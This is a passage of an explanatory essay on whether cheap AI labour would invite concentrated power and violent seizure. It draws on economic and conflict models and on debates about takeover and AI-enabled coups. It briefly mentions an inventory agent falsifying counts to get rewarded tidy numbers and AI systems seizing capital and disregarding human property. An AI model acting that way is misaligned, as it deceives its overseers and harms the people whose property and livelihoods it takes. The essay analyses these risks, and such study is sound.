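# Would a world of cheap AI labour be stable against concentrated power and violent seizure?

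## What cheap AI labour is and what could make such a world unstable

Cheap AI labour means AI systems and robots that do most mental and physical work for less than a human's subsistence wage (the pay a person needs to stay alive), and whose numbers an owner can increase by spending money. Most discussion of such a workforce is about jobs and growth, but there is also the question of whether its owners would remain at peace with each other and with everyone else.

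Suppose an owner of a million robot workers borders a weaker neighbour with good farmland. The owner can buy the land, trade machines for its grain, or send the robots to seize it. Rulers have had this choice for thousands of years, but seizing land used to mean finding soldiers, feeding them and getting them to march, which left fewer people to work the fields at home. Robots sent to fight also stop producing, but their owner doesn't have to persuade them to go, and no families at home grieve for the ones destroyed.

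An owner here is the person, company or state that decides what a body of AI labour does, whether or not they hold legal title to it. A general who commands robots that a ministry paid for counts as their owner. Shareholders don't count unless they can give the robots orders. Appropriation means gaining resources by force or the threat of it, rather than by producing or trading for them. It includes cases where a neighbour signs a bill of sale because robots are standing at the border.

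Cheap AI labour differs from human labour in that people can own it, copy it, and direct it without needing its consent.

People have owned workers before, under slavery, but slaves ran away and rebelled, and their owners paid overseers and patrols to prevent it. Wage workers can quit, strike or emigrate, and much of ordinary people's bargaining power has rested on that. An obedient robot fleet does none of these things. It can also be stolen, and whoever captures both the machines and the means of commanding them gets a labour force that works as well for them as it did for the previous owner.

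AI labour can grow quickly because it can be copied. Raising a human worker takes about two decades, but a second copy of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, needs only a chip to run on, and a second robot needs a factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates the return on a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. Running almost around the clock, the robot works the hours of about five employees, so it brings in $250,000 a year against perhaps $25,000 for power and upkeep. It pays for itself in under six months, and an owner who reinvests everything could double the fleet in about that time. The calculation assumes a robot as good at the job as the person, which nobody can buy today. Even then, if the robot lasted five years, each human-equivalent year of work would cost around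 $9,000, far below a rich country's wages but still above the cost of bare survival in a poor one. Costs would have to fall further to meet the definition of cheap AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to, because mass production tends to cut a technology's price by a similar fraction each time the total number made doubles, as happened with solar panels. They also expect the number of machines to grow fast, because a shortage of people to work alongside them has limited output until now, and robots that build robots would end that shortage.

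Consent is the feature that bears most directly on violence. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have fallen as a result. Developers also train AI systems to refuse, but this training does not carry over reliably from text to actions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports results from *RoboHarm*, a test in which six leading models faced the same kind of check in both settings. They refused 72% of the time in text and 18% of the time when controlling a robot. Better training may close that gap, but the refusals would still depend on whoever does the training, and an owner with enough control over the models could remove the refusals.

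### Four outcomes that people often run together

Four things could go wrong in a world of cheap AI labour, and each can happen without the others, though people who worry about this future often treat them as one. Wealth may become very unequal. Power may concentrate, meaning that a few people gain a lasting ability to impose their will on the rest, who cannot remove or resist them. Owners may use violence to take what belongs to others. Or AI systems may act against their owners.

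Extreme inequality and concentrated political power can exist without each other. Full automation, the point at which human labour no longer holds back the production of anything important, could produce extreme inequality without coercion. One family might own half the robots but still pay its taxes, lose lawsuits to its tenants and get one vote per person like everybody else. Power could also be concentrated in a country where wealth is equal. A ruling committee might command every police robot, abolish elections and send each citizen, including its own members, the same monthly income. Nobody would fight the committee, because nobody could win, and the citizens would have no way to remove it. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately with AI in place of human supporters, is one way such a committee could take power.

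The aggressor in a violent appropriation can be poorer than the victim, and the gains can be temporary. Iraq seized all of Kuwait in August 1990, although Kuwaitis were much richer per head, and a coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. AI systems can act against their owners in small ways that outsiders may never hear about, such as when a stock-keeping agent falsifies its counts because its training rewarded tidy numbers.

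The distinction between disobedient machines and ambitious owners matters most, because much writing on AI risk focuses almost entirely on the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They list "*human* takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Perfect obedience would prevent a revolt by the machines but would not restrain their owner, and a conqueror would want an obedient army anyway. So suppose the million robots at the border do exactly what their owner wants.

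These outcomes can lead to one another. Someone with great wealth can buy robots and use them to seize land, and with enough land and robots, they may leave no one able to object. Any of these steps could fail, depending on facts about war, trade and politics.

### Two kinds of peace

An arrangement is stable when no person or group that could overturn it would gain by doing so. For example, farmland is safe from a robot owner who cannot take it, or who would lose more by taking it than the land is worth.

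Peace alone is weak evidence that power is spread out. Suppose two valleys have a million robots each, and both are so well defended that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Now suppose instead that one valley conquered the other ten years ago. There is no fighting in either case, and both meet the definition of stability. The conquered valley may meet it better, because the losers have nothing left to rebel with. But power is still spread out only in the first case, so anyone who measures success by years without war will miss the concentration of power in the second.

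A peace can be real but short-lived if one side grows faster than the other. Suppose the two valleys each start with a million robots, and one fleet doubles every six months while the other doubles every year. After two years, one valley has sixteen million robots and the other has four million. Defences that made an attack pointless at the start may no longer do so, and both sides can see the change coming. The relative sizes of human populations and armies have rarely changed that fast except through war.

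### Where things stand in late 2026

Nobody owns a workforce like this yet. The software is much closer to it than the robots are.

The best figures on unaided work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which examined research tasks that the company's staff had handed to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. The 46% also covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, so it is higher than the agents' success rate across all work would be.

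Performance is also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real office tasks in November, none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its capability index (summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Still, OpenAI's researchers evidently get some value from agents, since they now keep them running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

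The number of agents that the world can run is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares that estimated growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* another estimate by Li, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run some 30 to 170 million agents on leading models at once. Working nonstop, these agents would put in as many hours a week as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents. The comparison with employees counts only hours, and an hour from an agent that fails half its assignments is worth less than an hour from a competent person. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has also dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*.

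This capacity is already unevenly spread. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Robots lag far behind. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 84 simulated jobs, which included handling objects, walking, driving and flying. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 16, and all five models failed the same 63. The models could write programs to pick out objects in an image or calibrate a camera, but they would then move the arm to the right place and lose the object on the way, or stop because they had wrongly assessed the job as complete. The simulation also paused its physics while a model computed its next action, which would not happen in the real world.

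Models built specifically for robots do better on narrow jobs. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a real robot arm controlled by one such model, π0.5, succeeded in 64 of 100 trials at chores like stacking bowls and putting a marker in a mug. That success rate is respectable for research but far too low for farm work.

Bodies are scarce too, at least the versatile kind. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, so "a million robot workers" has been an ordinary figure for years, if arms bolted to a factory floor count. Humanoids are far fewer, and nobody agrees on how many there are:

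| Source | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, a market research firm, cited by Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* | close to 25,000 worldwide | about 70% to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres |
| TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) | about 19,100 worldwide | more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses |
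| A Chinese industry committee, cited by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* | more than 40,000 from China | "routine deployment", with no breakdown |

The claims about use are hard to reconcile. IDC's picture fits better with the deployments Sellers describes, each of which covers one task in one controlled area, such as moving totes in a warehouse or loading sheet metal at a BMW plant. Even at the highest of these rates, shipping a million humanoids would take about twelve years. But the rate will change. Sellers reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla was a year or more away from building 20,000 humanoids a week, and at that pace a million would take less than a year. Musk's production forecasts are not very reliable, but building the bodies looks like the easier problem. IDC's revenue figure already works out at about $29,600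 a robot, well under the $100,000 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, but no robot on sale at any price can cope with an unfamiliar field.

That ordering affects which dangers come first. AI workers that are good at computer work but poor at physical work could change hacking, surveillance and administration well before they could occupy farmland.

### The owner's choice

The choice at the border comes down to a comparison. Let V be what the land is worth to the owner, p the chance that an attack succeeds, C the cost of the fight, and L whatever other people make the owner lose afterwards, through lost trade or retaliation. Let T be the gain from the best peaceful deal. Taking beats trading when

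pV − C − L > T.

Say the land is worth $100 million to the owner and the neighbour will sell for $60 million, so that T is $40 million. An attack has an 80% chance of success and would cost the owner $10 million in wrecked machines and $15 million in lost trade. It is therefore worth $55 million, which is more than T, so the owner attacks. If other countries can raise the lost trade to $35 million, the attack is worth $35 million, which is less than T, so the owner buys the land instead.

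Cheap AI labour could change every term in this comparison, some in favour of attack and others against it. It may make both an attack and the neighbour's defences cheaper, or make peaceful production so rewarding that the land is hardly worth fighting over. The penalty L also applies only if somebody is still strong enough to impose it. Under what conditions, then, would an owner of cheap AI labour gain more by taking than by trading, and who could stop them?

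## What peaceful market models assume about property

Economists who model full automation seldom ask whether owners would seize property instead of trading for it. They assume that property is secure, meaning nobody can take what someone owns without consent or lawful process, and then work out who gets the income. The best-known recent example is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make inequality extreme unless governments tax capital heavily.

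### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Trammell and Patel begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn better returns than other people, so their share of wealth keeps rising until a war or a spendthrift heir brings it down. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, has always needed people to work it. A carpenter gets little out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and carpenters earned more.

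The other illustration is a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more. But if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before.

Inputs that behave like this are gross complements. Two inputs are gross substitutes if the one that accumulates takes a growing share of income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a version of the standard formula, which in its simplest form is

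Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Capital's share of income is then α(K/Y)^ρ. As capital outgrows output, that share falls if ρ is negative and rises if ρ is positive. With one unit of labour and α at one half, the incomes come out like this:

| Units of capital | Complements (ρ = −1): capital earns / labour earns | Substitutes (ρ = 1): capital earns / labour earns |
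|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.32 / 1.28 | 2.00 / 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 / 1.96 | 50.00 / 0.50 |

The middle column shows the self-correction: quadrupling the capital cuts its owners' total income by about a third and more than doubles what the workers earn. In the right-hand column, the owners keep everything that the new capital adds. Full automation would move the economy from the middle column to the right-hand one, because robots that don't need people to work alongside them stay useful however many there are. Workers don't necessarily get poorer, and Trammell and Patel accept that wages might even be very high, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

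The evidence for the first half of this story is good. A review they cite covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that if labour had not been a bottleneck, growth in the leading economies would have sped up over the centuries instead of staying roughly steady. The second half is an inference from what full automation means, since nobody has observed a fully automated economy.

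Growiec and colleagues expect AI programs to become abundant because software is easy to copy, and they expect the programs' share of income to fall towards zero along with that of human work. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of the chips and robots that the software runs on. This matters for the risk of violent seizure because chips and robots sit in buildings that an army can occupy.

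### How unequal, and on what conditions

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to around 0.75.

But people own different mixes of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in their own homes, and a cheap house isn't used to make robots. Company shares should gain much more from automation, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. Young, privately held AI companies have even fewer owners.

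Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at, "say, 0.95". They offer the number as an illustration, not as the result of a model. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could keep rising from there, since the rich can invest in private firms closed to small savers. Such firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines that make their cheap labour more productive.

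The stable level of 0.95 requires that everyone pays the same tax rate, saves at the same rate, earns the same return and has "suffered no wealth shocks". Trammell and Patel later drop the conditions about saving and returns, which makes inequality worse, but they keep the condition about shocks. A wealth shock can be a robot invasion as well as a bad investment, so this condition assumes that property is secure.

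### What comparative advantage proves

Another peaceful argument concerns people who own no machines at all. It rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's nineteenth-century explanation of why a country gains from trading even with one that is worse at making everything. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Each side can make something the other wants.
2. The two sides differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.
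3. Neither side can make unlimited amounts, so time spent on one good is lost to the other.
4. Each side can refuse any deal and live on what it makes for itself.

Some trade would therefore leave both sides better off than they would be alone. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for half the energy needed to make them, and the AI system gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, even though the AI system is 2,000 times more efficient at making hamburgers and 500 times more efficient at making videos.

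The theorem does not show that the owners of powerful AI would have good reason to live in peace with everyone else, though some people conclude this from it. It does not even guarantee that the weaker side can make a living. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour and makes ten units of a good in that hour, while a person makes one. Anybody can buy a unit from the AI worker's owner for 10 cents, so the person's wage cannot exceed 10 cents an hour. Sixteen hours of work would bring in at most $1.60. The trade still benefits both sides, in the sense that the person would rather have $1.60 than nothing.

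The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that well-paid jobs could remain plentiful even if AI becomes better at every task. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that the theorem of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from its original setting. The wage depends on one of these assumptions, that AI workers are scarce. If chips were so short that an AI worker cost $300 an hour, the person in the example could earn up to $30. But an owner who can buy more AI workers will keep adding them until their price falls close to the cost of running one. Smith's conclusion could therefore hold while AI labour is scarce, but it fails once AI labour is cheap in the sense used here. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people without capital would then survive, a question the theorem does not address.

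The fourth premise is the one that bears on violence. Trade makes both sides better off than they would be on their own, but as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, that comparison makes sense only if both sides can choose to be left alone, which horses never could. In the post's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still have each country specialise in what it is relatively good at, because that yields the most wine and cloth, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them.

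A comment in *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its possessions. Someone else in the discussion objects to the claim that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. The objection is right, since the fur trade went on for generations, but the settlers also took the land.

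The missing comparison is the one the robot owner faced at the border. If the attack is sure to succeed, p is 1 and the condition for taking becomes

V − C − L > T.

Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage shows only that T, the gain from trade, is not negative, which is true whether or not seizure would yield more. Suppose the prize is worth 30, seizing it costs 10 including any retaliation, and trade is worth 2. Seizure yields 20, more than trade, so the owner seizes the prize. If better locks, guards or allies raise the total cost to 29, seizure yields only 1 and the owner trades.

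The size of T depends on the trading partner. A person who can offer only ten-cent labour gives the owner very little to lose, so that person's land is safe only if it is hard to seize. Two robot owners with different minerals under their soil might have a great deal to lose by fighting.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, makes the most developed case that trade would prevail over violence. The paper is about AI systems with goals of their own, but its reasoning also applies to rival owners. In its model, the two sides start in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. Giving both sides rights to hold property and make contracts lets them make many small trades, and over time the gains add up to far more than either could win in a war.

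Counting future gains changes the example, because trade worth 2 a year for ever is worth 40 today at an interest rate of 5%, twice the net gain from seizure. But Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. At 100% a year, the same trade is worth only 2 today, while seized robots could start building more robots at once. The argument from future trade therefore gets weaker as growth speeds up, unless the gains from trade grow almost as fast as the rest of the economy.

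### Who enforces the ownership

Owning a farm or a share in a company means that a register names the owner and that courts, police and, in the last resort, soldiers will enforce the entry. Economists can usually take this enforcement for granted because courts and police change slowly. But cheap AI labour could replace police and soldiers in the same years as it replaces other workers, and ownership would then depend on whether the people who command the machines chose to enforce it.

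Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, made a related objection in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. Kulveit argues that people's control over a state depends on much more than their economic weight, because they also do the state's thinking, staff its security forces, and can vote or revolt. Kulveit expects the state to become less dependent on people in all these ways at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. Anyone who lived off investments would then be relying on a state that no longer needed them for anything. Kulveit also predicts that AI systems will end up owning most capital. That is a separate danger, and the point about security forces applies just as much if the machines are perfectly obedient.

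Trammell and Patel saw part of this. They write that concentrated ownership of capital would bring "a worrisome concentration of political and military power", and that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down revolutions without popular support. They also warn that a country which attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. They hope that real power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being needed for production, so that ordinary people who lost their jobs might still be dangerous enough to demand a say. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus, though they would prefer a milder arrangement.

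Kulveit answers that an engineered disease is a far greater threat to people than to a state run by machines. This is less convincing if people still own the machines, because the disease could infect the owners too. Kulveit also argues, more convincingly, that if such threats worked, rulers would have every reason to keep the population small or closely confined.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion "very, very obviously" follows from eight premises, four of them unstated. One of the unstated premises is that everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Yet the essay itself calls for heavy taxes on wealth, which Zvi describes as the "nice" way of not respecting property. If voters stay in control, Zvi expects them to redistribute on a huge scale. If they lose control, he expects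 whoever gains it to decide who owns what. Fortunes can therefore grow for ever only under a government that is strong enough to protect them from every robber but never inclined to tax or rob them itself. Trammell and Patel could reply that their figures describe what happens without redistribution, and that they want governments to prevent that outcome.

Zvi also quotes two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asserting human property claims against a superintelligence to waving a crayon note at the sea. This comparison has little force if the machines are obedient, because they would enforce whatever claims their owners told them to. Oliver Habryka argues from history that property has often failed to survive changes of this size, and this argument applies even then.

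The technology analyst Ben Thompson raises similar doubts in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain subject to human control and the property law of 2025, and expects abundance to change what people mean by property. He also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if robots can give everyone everything, though ownership would matter if the owner could stop them from doing so.

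Thompson's last objection is that new kinds of jobs can replace old ones. About 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, and 1% did two centuries later. Thompson thinks people will go on wanting things from other people, such as company, art and podcasts. If so, some workers would keep an income, contrary to the model, but a strike by these workers would not be much of a threat to a government with robot police.

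### Whether a conditional model is good enough

One defence of the economists is that every model leaves something out. The economist Brian Albrecht, whom Zvi quotes, admits he has no good intuition for what will happen across galaxies in a thousand years, and concludes that "building from the basics seems reasonable". Trammell and Patel make a similarly limited claim, describing their aim as exploring what follows if Piketty's model is right and AI brings about the world it describes. Even someone who expects a war can use the result, because it shows how much wealth there would be to seize and who would hold it.

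Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, warns in the same collection of quotations that predictions like this rest on a series of assumptions, and that people forget how fragile that makes them. If each of Zvi's eight premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were true would be about 17%. But they aren't independent, since a government that kept order would make several of them true at once, so the chance could be much higher.

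A conditional model is useful as long as its readers remember the condition, and the essay makes this harder than it should be. Its opening paragraph lists large wars among the things that reset inequality, and the essay later says that such shocks could disappear if people use AI "to lock in a more stable world". Two sentences after that, it predicts that without a global tax "approximately everything will eventually belong to" those who are richest at the transition. A careful reader can tell that the condition still applies, but anyone who quotes that sentence alone will lose it. Another claim does seem to have been toned down, since Stratechery quotes the essay as saying that the old correction mechanism "will break", while the essay now says that it "is likely to break".

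Readers differed in whether they kept the condition that property stays secure. Forethought, a research group that interviewed Trammell on its podcast, leaves it out of its summary of the main conclusions, which include that Piketty was right about the future and that dynasties will matter far more. Growiec and colleagues repeat the Gini figures and the claim that taxing capital may be the only way to reduce inequality. They make that claim conditional on widespread automation but not on secure property. Only the critics, Zvi and Thompson, kept the property assumption, and they did so to attack it. Four readers are far too few to generalise from, and a podcast summary has little room for caveats.

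Growiec and colleagues are much more explicit about the limits of their analysis. They describe a future in which AI systems disregard human property, capture all physical capital and set people's incomes as they please, possibly at zero. They say that their redistribution policies "will become irrelevant" in that case, and that the rest of their analysis assumes the world has avoided it.

This marks an exclusion well, but the exclusion covers only AI systems that take things for themselves. The paper's formulas include a term for the share of capital whose income goes to foreigners or to independent AI systems, and according to the paper, it makes no difference to inequality at home which of them receives it. A foreign conquest would fit into the same term, but the paper treats the outflow to foreigners as ordinary ownership. A reader could conclude that property is safe as long as AI systems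 are obedient.

### The earlier dispute over brain emulations

Much of this argument took place years earlier, about emulations of human brains. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which people scan human brains and run them as software. These emulations, or "ems", displace humans from most jobs. Because ems are easy to copy, competition pushes nearly all wages down to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Unlike the AI labour considered here, ems have interests of their own.

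Humans in this world can't earn wages, but they own investments, and their total wealth rises fast even as their share of all wealth falls. A 2016 Econlib review quotes Hanson describing their situation as "a comfortable retirement". Hanson thinks they might be treated like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". In an earlier blog post, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to, where retirees mostly need the locals to be law-abiding enough to leave their property alone.

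Hanson is hopeful because ems may hesitate to rob humans if both depend on the same legal and financial systems. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive similarly argues that anyone who tolerates expropriation has to fear being next.

The economist Bryan Caplan was not reassured, because ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. He argues in a Bet On It blog post, named *The Age of Em* after the book, that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year, or a hundred generations, would be around 40%. Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan assumes that the risk never falls, but a legal system that had lasted fifty generations might well be sturdier than a new one. Still, any economy that runs much faster than ours would put its property laws through more upheaval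 in each calendar year.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a response to Hanson's earlier papers, had already gone further. It argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could test one emulation thoroughly for loyalty, save it, and make billions of copies to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. After a short period of work, each copy could be replaced with a fresh one from the same saved state, before it had time to change its mind. There might be one police officer for every other resident.

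Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat it as routine, since it deletes and replaces its members every day and could use the spoils to build new hardware. The same retaliation therefore gives the superorganism a much smaller L in the inequality. The example carries over only partly to people who own robots, because an owner who can write off 90% of a robot army as a business expense still has a 90% chance of dying if they live in the country that gets hit.

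Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination, and do so more efficiently. Keeping values uniform across a very large group takes a lot of resources, and an army of identical short-lived copies would learn and innovate less. These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would absorb everything. But Hanson also writes that ems would need enforced property rights to prevent copies of other ems from robbing or enslaving them. That leaves open who would enforce those rights, and Shulman's loyal police are one possible answer. Shulman also saw a peaceful use for them, in which rival powers would set up joint inspection teams to check compliance with a treaty and regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home.

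In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg made the assumption about property open to investigation. The resource that matters most to an emulation is processor time. The two consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to it, but expect emulation to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. How easy it is to steal depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Their advice on publishing the technology also depends on security, because they think openness makes emulation safer if computers can be kept secure and possibly more dangerous if they can't.

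## How cheap AI labour changes the choice between producing and seizing

The economics of conflict drops the assumption that property is secure. People in its models can make and trade things or take what others have made, and they choose how much effort to put into each. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first such model, in 1954. Other economists almost entirely ignored it until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject more than thirty years later.

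These models improve on the comparison at the border, which assumed a fixed 80% chance of a successful attack. In practice, that chance depends on how heavily both sides have armed, and each side decides how much to arm in response to the other.

### From arms to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the amounts the sides spend on fighting. The most common one is

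p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m).

Here p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and G1 and G2 are the two sides' quantities of arms, or "guns". The parameter m is called decisiveness. It measures how far "force preponderance", as Hirshleifer (2000) puts it in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, turns into success. Equal arms give even odds whatever m is, but an advantage in arms is worth more when m is high:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with twice the arms | With four times | With ten times |
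|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1/2 | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 99% |

So the owner at the border would need four times the neighbour's arms for an 80% chance if m were 1, and sixteen times as many if m were 1/2.

The parameter m can also be read as a measure of how little luck matters in war. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) explains that when m is near zero, chance decides the war whatever the size of the armies, and when m is very large, the stronger side always wins. The value of m depends on the weapons and organisation of the time. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that it was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

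Defenders often do better than attackers with the same arms, which we can represent by multiplying the defender's term in the formula by a constant. If the constant is 3, a defender with equal arms wins 75% of the time. For even odds, an attacker then needs three times the defender's arms if m is 1, and 81 times if m is 1/4. A modest defensive advantage is very hard to overcome when decisiveness (m) is low.

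### Guns and butter

Suppose two owners each have resources R, which could be robots, land or electricity. Each puts an amount G into arms and uses the rest to make goods, which economists call butter, at one unit of goods per unit of resources. The winner takes all the goods, so owner 1 expects to end up with

p1 × (2R − G1 − G2).

An extra unit of arms raises owner 1's chance of winning but leaves one unit less to win. When both sides have the same amount of arms, G, the formula implies that the extra unit raises p1 by m/(4G). The prize at that point is 2(R − G). The lost unit of goods matters to owner 1 only in the event of victory, which has a probability of one half. Owner 1 therefore keeps arming until the gain equals the cost:

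(m/4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2.

This simplifies to m(R − G) = G, and so

G = mR/(1 + m).

Each owner puts half of its resources into arms if m is 1, and a fifth if m is 1/4. An owner with 100 units of resources would have 100 units of goods if property were secure, but can expect only 50 when m is 1, even though neither side gains an advantage.

The share that goes to arms, m/(1 + m), doesn't depend on R. Two owners would each arm half their robots whether they had a million each or a billion. Better robots don't lower the share either. If robots make ten times as many goods, each unit of arms means giving up ten times as many goods, but there are also ten times as many to seize, and the two effects cancel. Abundance alone therefore does not bring peace in this model. The model assumes that owners value the billionth crate of goods as much as the first, so it leaves out the possibility that people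 who have everything they want have no reason to steal. But one owner who is never satisfied would be enough to make the others arm.

The model predicts arming, which need not lead to fighting. The same p1 can stand for owner 1's share of the goods in a settlement reached under threat of war. Why rivals would fight instead of settling is a separate problem.

### Exclusive access matters more than cheapness

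AI labour could also make the arms themselves cheaper. To see the effect, suppose that two sides compete for a mine worth a fixed amount V, that m is 1, and that a unit of arms costs side 1 an amount c1 and side 2 an amount c2. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses this kind of set-up, with a separate unit cost for each competitor. Side 1 expects

V × G1/(G1 + G2) − c1G1.

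Side 1 buys arms until one more unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as the unit costs, which happens when VG2/(G1 + G2)² = c1. For side 2, the condition is VG1/(G1 + G2)² = c2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives G2/G1 = c1/c2, so side 2 wins with probability

c1/(c1 + c2).

Both sides spend the same amount of money, Vc1c2/(c1 + c2)², though the side with cheaper arms gets more for it. If the mine is worth $100 million, the results are:

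| Price of a unit of arms | Each side spends | Side 2's chance of winning | Side 1's expected profit | Side 2's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for both | $25 million | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |
| $1 for side 1, 10 cents for side 2 | $8.3 million | 91% | $0.8 million | $82.6 million |
| 10 cents for both | $25 million | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |

The outcome depends more on who has access to cheap AI labour than on how cheap it is. If only side 2 can buy arms at a tenth of the old price, its expected profit more than triples. If both sides can, each buys ten times as many arms for the same total spending as before, and the odds stay even.

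Total spending is also lowest in the lopsided contest, because side 1 gets so little for each dollar that it spends very little. Someone who judged the danger by military budgets would therefore think the world had become safer when one side was about to get almost everything.

A partial lead matters less. If side 1 brings its own price down to 20 cents, side 2's chance of winning falls from 91% to 67%. Low decisiveness also protects the side that is behind, since a tenfold price advantage gives only a 64% chance of winning when m is 1/4. But an owner who is ahead in AI might have more resources as well as cheaper arms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI could become the basis of a state's economic competitiveness by automating labour, and could also let it dominate rivals militarily.

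### When the weaker side does better

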